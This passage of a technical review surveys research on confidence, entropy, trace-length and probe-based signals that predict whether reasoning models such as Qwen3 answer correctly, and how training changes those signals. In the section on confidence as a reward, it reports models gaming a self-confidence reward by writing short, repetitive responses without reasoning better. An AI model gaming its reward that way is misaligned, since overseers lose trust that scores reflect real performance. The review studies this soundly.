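Reasoning training alone does not explain the reversal. *CoT-Kinetics* (2025) tested CoE-R and CoE-C on QwQ-32B and six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, CoE-R worked as intended on all seven, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.74. CoE-C reversed on only one, the distilled 70B Llama model, where its AUROC was 0.36. This fits the results of Vilas and colleagues, whose related measure worked as intended on a DeepSeek-distilled model but reversed on Qwen3-14B.

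The reversal may therefore have more to do with Qwen3 than with long reasoning in general, but it doesn't appear in every test of Qwen3. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), CoE-R scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on MMLU-Pro for Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. That study kept only responses with a valid final answer, which may account for part of the difference.

The perplexity results in Furuya and Tanimura's table probably contain a sign error. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the AUROC is 0.76 for the average probability of the most likely token but 0.24 for perplexity. These results conflict, since the two signals measure nearly the same thing. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the two AUROCs add up to about 1 for six of the seven models. The researchers say they reversed the sign of perplexity so that high scores mean confidence, but this step was probably left out. The exception is gpt-oss-20b, which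 has 0.50 for probability and 0.59 for perplexity on MATH-500, so subtracting every value in the perplexity row from 1 isn't a safe correction.

### Raising and lowering StALT in Qwen3-4B

Comparisons between models mix the effects of size, architecture and training. Furuya and Tanimura therefore ran further experiments on Qwen3-4B, using 472 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, taken from s1K-1.1, a dataset that includes DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. They predicted that StALT would rise when the model had to reason more and fall when it had to reason less.

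The first comparison covered the base model, before any reasoning training, and the finished model with thinking off and on. Average StALT and accuracy were both lowest in the base model, higher in the finished model with thinking off, and highest with thinking on. Outputs were only slightly longer with thinking off than in the base model, so longer output is unlikely to explain the whole increase in StALT.

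On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, StALT was highest with thinking off, even though those responses were the shortest. Turning thinking on nearly tripled the length and clearly improved accuracy, but lowered StALT to the base model's level. The deep-thinking ratio similarly fell at higher effort while accuracy rose. Furuya and Tanimura suggest, without testing it, that long traces on these questions contain many tokens spent on recalling facts and comparing options, which lower the average. StALT compares neighbouring tokens, so it may also depend on the kind of text the model writes, such as equations or prose.

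In the second experiment, the prompt included half of DeepSeek-R1's worked solution to each problem, all of it, or all of it plus the answer. As the prompt included more, the model answered more accurately and wrote less. Average StALT dipped with half a solution but returned almost to its original level with a full one, which seems to contradict the prediction.

The cause is a change in the mix of traces. StALT fell among both correct and incorrect traces, but correct traces have higher values and their share grew. Suppose correct traces average 10, incorrect ones average 6, and half the traces are correct. The overall average is 8. If the two averages drop to 9 and 5 while accuracy rises to 75%, the overall average is still 8. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern within each group.

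In the third experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's traces for these 472 problems and tested it on the same problems. Accuracy rose slightly, while StALT fell steadily and faster than length. They interpret this as a shift from reasoning to remembered patterns, which is plausible because the model had seen the solutions. But fine-tuning can also change the size of hidden states or the style of the text, and either change could lower StALT even if the model reasons just as much. On GPQA Diamond, the same fine-tuning lowered StALT, length and accuracy together.

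### What "thinking off" leaves in place

Qwen3 still reasons with thinking off, and Furuya and Tanimura also prompt it to reason step by step on the s1K-1.1 problems. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500. They found 646 with thinking off and 83,703 with it on. After adjusting for response length, these words were about 28 times as common with thinking on. Responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, contained none.

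Training both modes into the same weights seems to be why the model writes long responses even with thinking off. Wang and colleagues trained one model only on short answers and another on a mixture of short answers and long traces. With thinking off, the mixed model scored 77.4% on MATH-500 and wrote 2,971 tokens per problem, while the model trained only on short answers scored 53.1% and wrote 430. Training on long traces first and adding the short answers later made the thinking-off responses much shorter.

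StALT's rise between the two modes therefore can't show what the score would be if Qwen3-4B did not reason at all.

### A higher average and a better predictor

These experiments mostly report average StALT, which can rise without any change in how well StALT separates correct traces from incorrect ones. Furuya and Tanimura give no AUROC for Qwen3-4B with thinking off, so their results don't show whether StALT predicts correctness better with thinking on or off.

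Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, did compare AUROCs for Qwen3-4B in both modes, though for a different label. They planted a wrong intermediate result in arithmetic problems and tested whether signals could distinguish these problems from clean ones. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.990 with thinking off and 0.989 with it on. Peak entropy, the highest token entropy in the response, had an AUROC of 0.500 with thinking off and 0.308 with it on, so with thinking on, the model tended to be less uncertain on problems with planted errors. The probe could not predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.50.

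The entropy result is hard to trust. Its AUROC was exactly 0.500, as it would be if every trace had the same score, and the same value appeared for other models. Thinking also lowered accuracy on the clean problems from 29.1% to 12.8%, the opposite of its usual effect. Unfinished traces or answers the software failed to read could have caused the drop.

Prompting a model to reason can strengthen one signal and weaken another. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) tested detectors of false answers on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with and without a prompt to think step by step. On factual questions from PopQA, the prompt lowered the AUROC of perplexity from 0.68 to 0.63 and raised the AUROC of a hidden-state score from 0.55 to 0.61. On one version of HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, it raised the AUROC of perplexity from 0.63 to 0.76 and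 lowered the AUROC of the hidden-state score from 0.58 to 0.51.

The text of the traces shows a similar difference between modes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) sampled eight Qwen3-4B traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared only traces for the same problem. Traces with well-calibrated statements of confidence were more accurate than traces without them, by 0.31 for the thinking version and 0.52 for the instruct version. Traces that admitted uncertainty were about as accurate as those that didn't for the thinking version (+0.01) and slightly less accurate for the instruct version (−0.09).

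### Confidence as a switch for thinking

Confidence with thinking off can also help decide whether to turn thinking on. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, had Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b answer each question immediately, without any working. If confidence in that answer fell below a threshold, the model answered again with thinking on. They compared four measures:

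- the perplexity of the direct answer
- the margin, which is the gap in probability between the two most likely predictions
- P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct
- a confidence score that the model writes out itself

They used seven benchmarks, ranging from common-sense questions to graduate-level science. For each model and measure, they used 10% of the questions to choose the threshold, aiming to stay within one percentage point of the accuracy with thinking always on. The table shows the most effective measure for each model. The fourth column is the expected loss from skipping thinking on the same share of questions at random, and the last column compares the tokens saved with the number saved by never thinking.

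| Model and measure | Questions that still needed thinking | Change in accuracy (points) | Change if skipped at random (points) | Share of possible token savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, margin | 68% | −0.8 | −8.3 | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B, P(True) | 74% | −1.0 | −4.2 | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 91% | −0.7 | −2.0 | 7% |

Confidence clearly does better than chance here. The share of tokens saved is smaller than the share of questions where thinking is skipped, probably because the model is most confident on easy questions, where its traces would have been short. An oracle that turned thinking on only after a wrong direct answer would use it for 32 to 46% of the questions and be 4 to 5 points more accurate than thinking every time, because thinking sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one.

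The best measure for one model could be useless for another. Margin worked well on gpt-oss-20b, but on both Qwen3 models the chosen threshold sent every question to thinking. On Qwen3-32B, the margin and perplexity scores fell in too narrow a range to separate right answers from wrong ones. P(True) was the best measure for Qwen3-32B and often did worse than random choice on gpt-oss-20b. The task also matters. On GSM8K, direct answers were wrong so often that little thinking could be skipped.

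*The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) found a similar result for the same kind of decision. Methods that used internal states usually beat methods that asked the model, but none was best across all models and datasets. For example, a probe-based method was best on AIME 2025 with a 1.5B model (AUROC 0.722) but not with a 7B model.

An answer given without thinking can also help check one reached with thinking. *Thinking with Nothinking Calibration* (2025) treats disagreement between two answers as a sign of uncertainty. Comparing a thinking answer with a no-thinking answer left fewer errors than comparing it with a second thinking answer. This fits Althoubi's finding that Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to the same problem agree more often with thinking on, since comparing two answers can't reveal a mistake they share.

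## Reinforcement learning and distillation: how training changes length and confidence as signals

Unlike turning thinking on or off, training changes a model's weights, and so may change what a signal means. For instance, StALT fell when Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Comparing released models reveals little about such effects, because the models usually differ in family, size and data as well as in training method. The best evidence comes from comparing checkpoints of one model before and after a further stage of training.

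### Trace length before and after reasoning training

Trace length is an external signal, since anyone can count the visible tokens, but it has matched or beaten internal signals in several of the tests described so far. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) investigated when length becomes informative. They compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has had no training in long reasoning, with four reasoning models that also descend from Qwen2.5-32B.

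Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, mostly on medicine, science, trivia and general knowledge, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table gives the average AUROC of length (with shorter ranked as more likely to be correct), of stated confidence, and of the sum of the two after rescaling each to the same mean and spread.

| Model | Reasoning training | Length | Stated confidence | Sum |
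|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 0.598 | 0.684 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | Imitation of about 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | Imitation of more than 100,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.768 |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 traces | 0.685 | 0.724 | 0.746 |
| Skywork-OR1 | R1-Distill plus reinforcement learning | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.771 |

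Most of the improvement in length as a signal of correctness comes from imitation. Training on about 1,000 traces raised its AUROC from 0.598 to 0.738, and training on a hundred times as many did no better. Reinforcement learning added less. From R1-Distill to Skywork-OR1, which belong to the same lineage, the AUROC rose by 0.036 with one way of asking for confidence, and by 0.030 and 0.063 with two others.

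Length is a weak signal before reasoning training, although Devic and colleagues describe it as absent. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its average AUROC was 0.57 to 0.63, depending on the prompt. Length also works as a signal when the model isn't asked about its confidence. On OpenThinker2, it had an AUROC of 0.735 when the prompt asked only for an answer.

These results are pooled, with one response per question, so they don't show that length can pick the best of several attempts at the same problem. The 4,096-token limit seems to matter little here, even though a response that runs out of room is both long and probably wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and random sampling, the AUROCs were still 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and 0.693 for Skywork-OR1. Length was a much weaker signal on SuperGPQA, the hardest of the ten datasets, where its AUROC stayed between 0.57 and 0.60 for the four reasoning models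 with the prompt used in the table.

### Question difficulty and a bias in GRPO

Devic and colleagues tested whether length predicts errors only because hard questions need longer traces. They used 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had sorted by difficulty, and found that OpenThinker2's trace length still predicted correctness better than chance within each level. This controls only loosely for difficulty, since problems at the same level can still vary a lot in how hard they are. Mallappa's within-problem test of length on MATH-500 is firmer evidence, at least for one distilled model.

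Another possible cause is GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts. An attempt with a higher reward than the group average gets a positive advantage $A$, and one with a lower reward gets a negative advantage. GRPO then divides each attempt's contribution by its length $T$, so each token gets a push of

$$\frac{A}{T}$$

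GRPO divides an attempt's advantage by its length in tokens, so a wrong attempt with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00025 if it has 4,000. GRPO therefore discourages long wrong attempts less than short ones, and it favors short correct attempts over long ones. This alone could teach a model to write at length when it is wrong.

Dr. GRPO is a variant that removes the division by length. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each algorithm for 192 steps, then tested it on the same ten datasets:

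| Checkpoint | AUROC of length | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.558 | 0.618 |
| After GRPO | 0.585 | 0.559 |
| After Dr. GRPO | 0.591 | 0.569 |

Length improved as a signal of correctness about as much without the bias as with it. Skywork-OR1 supports the same conclusion, since its reinforcement learning also left out the division. But the gains in the 7B model are small, and nearly half of the average gain with Dr. GRPO comes from one dataset, TriviaQA. The experiment also doesn't explain the much larger jump in the distilled models. Those models were trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, so they may have inherited a length bias from its training.

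Stated confidence became a worse signal of correctness in this experiment, although it improved in the 32B models. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right, so training did not encourage the model to keep its stated confidence informative.

### Counting "maybe"

Devic and colleagues think that length predicts whether a trace is correct because longer traces contain more forking tokens, such as "maybe" and "wait". At these tokens, the model's next-token entropy is high on average, which means it had other plausible choices. For each dataset, they counted how often the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy appeared in each response.

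For OpenThinker2, this count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for length. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the count had 0.586 and length had 0.595. Counting a single word, such as "maybe" or "Alternatively", gave 0.724 for OpenThinker2, but that figure uses the best word for each dataset, chosen after seeing the labels. Without that advantage, a fixed list of six words, including "perhaps", "however" and "or", did almost as well as length.

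The explanation is plausible, but these counts are weak evidence for it. Longer traces usually contain more of any common word, and in the reasoning models the median correlation between length and the forking-token count was well above 0.8. The number of forking tokens per thousand tokens would be a better test, and in Mallappa's data that rate was only slightly higher in incorrect traces. Most of the count's predictive power may therefore come from its correlation with length.

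### Three models told to skip thinking

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, compared models with different training more directly. They chose QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B as examples of reinforcement learning and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B as an example of distillation. Each prompt included a finished thinking block with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The models sometimes answered immediately and sometimes started reasoning anyway, especially on hard problems.

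The researchers measured the perplexity of the inserted sentence, which is high when a model assigns the sentence a low probability. They also measured the attention from the prompt's last token to the question and to the inserted block, averaged over ten middle layers. Each pair of attention figures compares cases where the model answered directly with cases where it resumed reasoning.

| | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B | Distilled 14B model |
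|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed reasoning on MATH-500 | 76% | 17% | 51% |
| Extra perplexity when it resumed | 22% | 42% | 19% |
| Attention to the question | 11.9% → 14.8% | 21.8% → 25.5% | 14.4% → 18.8% |
| Attention to the inserted block | 66.3% → 59.4% | 40.4% → 38.9% | 51.0% → 44.2% |

In all three models, resumed reasoning was associated with higher perplexity, more attention to the question and less to the inserted block, so the direction of each relationship carried over between models. But the measured levels don't sort the models by training, since the distilled model falls between the other two in how often it resumed reasoning and in how it divided its attention when it answered directly.

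On these measures, the distilled model differed from the others only in its overall perplexity, which was much lower. Zhu and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model decisive and possibly overconfident, while reinforcement learning preserves uncertainty. But the distilled model is also less than half the size of the others, and a fixed sentence can be more predictable to a model whose training text contained similar phrases. Qwen3-32B's training also included fine-tuning, so it isn't a pure case of reinforcement learning.

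Perplexity here predicts whether a model will resume reasoning, which is different from whether its answer is right. The resumed reasoning was often useful, and accuracy fell when the researchers suppressed it by limiting attention to the question.

### What reinforcement learning does to entropy

Reinforcement learning changes token entropy by raising some logits and lowering others. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, use an approximation from earlier work for the change in entropy $h$ at one position:

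$$\Delta h \approx -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p(v),\, \Delta z_v\big)$$

$\Delta z_v$ is the change in the logit of token $v$, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls if training mostly raises the logits of tokens that are already likely. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.500. Raising the first token's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.478, while raising the second's by 0.1 increases it to 0.522. In training runs on Qwen2.5 models, the approximation correctly predicted the direction of 42 of 44 entropy changes between successive checkpoints.

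So reinforcement learning can move token entropy either way. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared it with answer entropy, which applies the same formula to the final answers of 32 attempts at a problem. Answer entropy is 0 if all the attempts agree. It fell in every model and on every benchmark they tested, but token entropy did not:

| Model | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Accuracy |
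|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

ProRL-1.5B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B after further reinforcement learning, so its row compares the same model before and after that training. Token entropy and answer entropy both fell in Skywork's model and in two AceReason models from Nvidia.

One model can have higher average token entropy than another but lower answer entropy, because many token choices don't affect the answer. For example, suppose two models each write 1,000-token traces. The first chooses between two equally likely wordings 100 times, and every trace ends in 204. Its average token entropy is 0.069 and its answer entropy is 0. The second makes one choice between two equally likely methods, one leading to 204 and the other to 25, and everything after that is certain. Its average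 token entropy is only 0.0007, so it looks far more confident token by token, but its answer entropy is 0.69, and two attempts at the problem disagree half the time.

A milder version of this appears in real models. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 vs. 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 vs. 0.50), and the models ranked the same way on all five benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning can also limit how much any signal can help, because a score can only select a correct trace if at least one of the sampled traces is correct. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to GRPO. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, DAPO scored 40.8% with a single attempt, compared with 36.0% for fine-tuning. With 256 attempts per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9% of the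 problems at least once, but the DAPO model solved only 55.2%. The model before either training reached 63.2%. The experiment held the starting model and dataset fixed, which comparisons of released models can't do, but it did not test any signals.

### Failed traces keep higher entropy

Yu and colleagues came closer to testing the signal itself. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 problems with six reinforcement-learning methods, then compared token entropy in correct and incorrect traces. Average entropy was higher in the incorrect traces for all 12 checkpoints they compared.

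Those averages could reflect problem difficulty, since the correct and incorrect traces came from partly different problems. A second comparison therefore used only problems with at least eight correct and eight incorrect attempts, which left 40 to 57 problems per checkpoint. Incorrect traces still had higher entropy in all 12 cases, and in 10 of them the 95% confidence interval ruled out equal entropy. The other two cases came from GTPO, which drives entropy close to zero early in training.

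This is good evidence that token entropy keeps its usual direction after reinforcement learning, at least in one model family and with one training run per method. It doesn't show how well entropy separates individual correct traces from incorrect ones, because the averages can differ reliably even when AUROC is modest. It also leaves out problems that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

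Entropy was of little use for comparing the trained models. GTPO's 7B model had almost no token entropy but still solved 71.0% of MATH-500, about the same as GRPO's 71.8%. An entropy threshold chosen for one of these models could fail on another, even though both started from the same weights.

### When confidence is the reward

If confident traces tend to be correct, a model might learn from its own confidence, without an answer key. This would be especially useful for code, where checking a program requires good test cases. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, describe one recipe behind such rewards. A measure of confidence gives each of the response's $T$ tokens a score $g_t$, and the reward depends only on the average score:

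$$\text{reward} = f(\bar g), \qquad \bar g = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T}{T}$$

The function $f$ can rescale the average, but the four versions tested leave it unchanged. They score tokens by self-certainty, negative entropy, the log-probability of the chosen token, and the probability gap between the two most likely tokens.

They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems with each reward. For comparison, they trained it with GRPO and a reward for passing test cases, which reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench after 100 steps. The confidence rewards did well at first, with the entropy reward peaking at 16.6% after 30 steps and the log-probability reward at 15.1% after 50. After that, the confidence-trained models stopped improving or got worse, and the one trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

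| | Step 10 | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Test-case reward, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | about 7,300 | 731 to 1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6 to 36.2 | 24.5 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.002 |

The models had become more confident by writing short, repetitive responses. Some of the ablation results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with this table. Three of the four rewards led to responses of about 8,000 tokens or more, close to the maximum length, although the settings were apparently the same. Entropy fell almost to zero in those runs, so the reward had again raised confidence without improving reasoning.

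The reward is higher for attempts that are more confident than the others, whether or not they are right. Early in training, the more confident attempts are correct often enough for accuracy to rise. But a model can also raise its confidence by skipping difficult steps or repeating itself, and training reinforces those changes just as strongly.

After 105 steps of training on self-certainty, confidence was higher for both correct and incorrect programs. Higher confidence alone would not be a problem, but the two distributions also overlapped more, so confidence separated correct from incorrect programs less well than in the GRPO model. Confidence scores from a model trained this way therefore need to be rechecked against known answers, even if they worked before training.

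A short period of confidence training does no lasting harm, but it doesn't help much. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to the test-case reward after 50 steps, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as when it was trained with the test-case reward from the start. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%. Responses also became shorter in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-4B, although less uniformly in Qwen3-4B.

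### TokenProbe: confidence relative to the rest of the trace

Because training can shift the overall level of confidence, a score might hold up better if it compares each token only with others in the same trace. TokenProbe, which Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, introduce, does this. It is the share of tokens whose log-probability is above the trace's own average:

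$$\text{TokenProbe} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\left[\ell_t > \bar\ell\right]$$

TokenProbe is the fraction of tokens in a trace whose log-probability $\ell_t$ is above the trace's average, $\bar\ell$. Log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and −1.7 average −0.5, and three of the four are above that, so TokenProbe is 0.75. Log-probabilities of −0.1, −0.1, −0.9 and −0.9 have the same average, but TokenProbe is 0.5. The score is high when a trace has a few very uncertain tokens among many fairly confident ones. Doubling every log-probability would not change it.

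The researchers sorted responses to mathematics problems into four equal groups by TokenProbe. The table compares the lowest and highest groups:

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.3% → 73.3% | 8,048 → 5,554 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 39.1% → 72.7% | 9,623 → 6,271 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.5% → 92.9% | 10,555 → 4,524 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% → 90.4% | 10,825 → 5,017 |

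Accuracy rises with TokenProbe in every model, but this comparison mixes easy and hard problems. For Qwen3-4B, average TokenProbe was 0.782 in correct responses and 0.754 in incorrect ones. It was 0.786 on MATH-500 and 0.764 on AIME 2025, so the difference between the benchmarks is almost as large as the difference between correct and incorrect responses.

Length may also contribute. TokenProbe scores are higher in the final answer text than in the thinking part, by 0.040 for Qwen3-4B, so a response with little thinking tends to score higher because a larger share of it is answer text.

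Zeng and colleagues also used the score in reinforcement learning. Unlike the rewards that Jin and colleagues tested, the score only supplements a reward for correct answers. One version gives extra credit to high-confidence stretches of correct attempts and penalizes the remaining tokens if the response is too long. With responses limited to 8,192 tokens, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61.9% to 68.3% and cut its average response from 6,252 tokens to 2,313. Part of the accuracy gain probably comes from responses that previously reached the limit before finishing. On Qwen3-0.6B, the same method lowered accuracy from 40.7% to 36.3%.

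Supervised fine-tuning of a student on a teacher's traces went badly when the traces were shortened by removing low-confidence passages. Some of the deleted passages were useful corrections, so the student learned to jump between steps that no longer followed from each other. It fell into repetitive loops, and the relationship between TokenProbe and correctness reversed. Because loops are easy to predict, the student's wrong responses can look confident.

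The gaps in the shortened traces are a more likely cause of this reversal than imitation itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also learned by imitation, but its correct responses had higher TokenProbe than its incorrect ones (0.757 compared with 0.726), so distillation doesn't always make confidence misleading.

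## Probes trained on traces with known outcomes

A probe learns from examples which patterns in a model's internal signals go with a right answer, whereas formulas such as self-certainty, Aligned Change and StALT assume a particular pattern in advance. A probe can find patterns that nobody would have written into a formula, but it needs traces labeled right or wrong, and it may learn quirks of its training problems that don't hold elsewhere.

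### Judging each intermediate answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes "wait" and tries again, so one trace can contain several answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge each of them:

1. They split a trace at blank lines and start a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
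2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, finds the answer in each chunk and compares it with the answer key. Chunks without an answer join the nearest chunk that has one.
3. They record the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's last token.
4. A two-layer network learns to predict the label from this one vector.

If $e$ is the hidden state, the network's output is

$$p = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big)$$

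ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. For 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the researchers chose a version without the first layer, which leaves a weighted sum passed through $\sigma$. With a hidden state of (2, −1) and weights of 0.5 and 0.4, the sum is 0.6, which $\sigma$ converts to a predicted 0.65 chance of a right answer.

The tests covered QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For the distilled Llama-8B model, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, about 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems. For the distilled Qwen-32B model, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers from 25 problems.

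The probabilities were mostly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error below 0.10 in 18 of the 24 cases and 0.14 at worst. But a well-calibrated probe may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, if 83% of answers are right, a probe that always outputs 0.83 is perfectly calibrated. Similarly, the QwQ-32B probe on GSM8K had a calibration error of only 0.03 but, at a cutoff of 0.5, classified almost every answer as correct.

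The probes also predicted correctness before an answer appeared. For the distilled Llama-8B model on MATH, accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through a chunk, 69% halfway and 79% at its peak. The main probe's precision and recall imply that about 70% of the test answers were right, so calling every answer right would have scored about the same. AUROC is therefore a better measure, and it also rose as the answer came closer.

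Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't write long traces, and suggest that training on long traces strengthens it. But that model gives one answer per problem, so its probe had about 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the distilled model. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) trained a different classifier on 5,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and reached an AUROC of 0.88 on MATH-500. A strong signal therefore doesn't require long reasoning, and the gap Zhang and colleagues found may come partly from the amount of training data.

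### When to stop writing

A probe that judges intermediate answers can be used to end a trace as soon as one looks right. Zhang and colleagues simulated this on finished MATH traces from the distilled Llama-8B model. Without early stopping, accuracy was 88.6%. Stopping at the first answer with a predicted chance of being correct above 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 used 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems. With a similar number of tokens, stopping based on the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for a fixed rule that always stops after a certain number of answers.

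Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use a probe to abandon responses that will probably fail. A model can later replace a right intermediate answer with a wrong one, or the reverse, so the probe predicts at every token whether the *final* answer will be right.

In training, every token gets the label of the finished response. This gives the probe the right target, the chance of success from that point, even though a failed response may have started well. If 100 responses pass through similar hidden states and 30 of them end correctly, predicting 0.30 for those states minimizes the training loss.

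Generation stops when the predicted chance of success falls below a threshold, which represents the value of not answering. With a threshold of 0.3, stopping is worth 0.3 and continuing with a 20% chance of success is worth 0.2. Davidov and colleagues prove that this rule never does worse than always answering if the predicted probabilities are exact. It can do worse than a rule that checks only once, at a later token, if responses with a low predicted chance of success sometimes recover.

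They tested it on Qwen2.5 and Phi-3, two models without long reasoning. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Phi-3 normally gets 16% right. When the rule limited it to a tenth of the problems, it got 64% of those right, compared with 34% for the baselines. For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best baseline. Part of the gain probably comes from answering the easier problems. Selecting easier problems is useful for abstention, but it doesn't help in choosing between several attempts at the same problem.

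### CLUE: distance to past successes and failures

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, replace the trained network with two averages. For each trace, they subtract the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, at every layer:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{end}} - h_{\text{start}}$$

CLUE averages $\Delta$ over 10,000 correct traces and, separately, over 10,000 incorrect ones. For a new trace, it measures the distance from the trace's $\Delta$ to each average at every layer, then takes the mean over layers. It classifies the trace as correct if the average for correct traces is closer. $\Delta$ resembles the drift vector of the Latent-Trajectory signals, but CLUE uses both the length and direction of $\Delta$, while Net Change uses only the length of the drift vector.

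For example, suppose that a model has one layer with two numbers per hidden state, that successes average (3, 1) and that failures average (1, 3):

| Change in the new trace | Distance to successes | Distance to failures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1) | 0.5 | 2.5 | correct |
| (2, 2.25) | 1.6 | 1.25 | incorrect |
| (6, 1) | 3 | 5.4 | correct |

CLUE ranks traces only by their distance to the success average. It therefore ranks the third trace below the second, even though it classifies the third as correct and the second as incorrect.

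Liang and colleagues describe the method as training-free because it involves no gradient steps. It still depends on 20,000 labeled traces for each model, taken from MATH and from AIME problems up to 2023. They tested it on Nemotron-1.5B and Polaris-4B, which had reinforcement learning, and on the distilled DeepSeek-8B. Each model wrote 64 traces per problem. The table gives accuracy in percent:

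| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | DeepConf | CLUE's top trace | Vote among CLUE's top 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 | 44.4 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2024 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 2025 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 56.6 | 55.7 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
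| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 61.1 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 |

Voting among the top 16 traces never did worse than the full vote, and it gained 3.8 points on average. The largest gain was four problems, on AIME 2024 with Nemotron-1.5B. On DeepSeek-8B, CLUE matched DeepConf on both AIME sets and beat it by one question on GPQA. Relying on the single top trace is riskier. For Polaris-4B on GPQA, the top trace scored 52.5%, while a random trace would have scored 55.2%.

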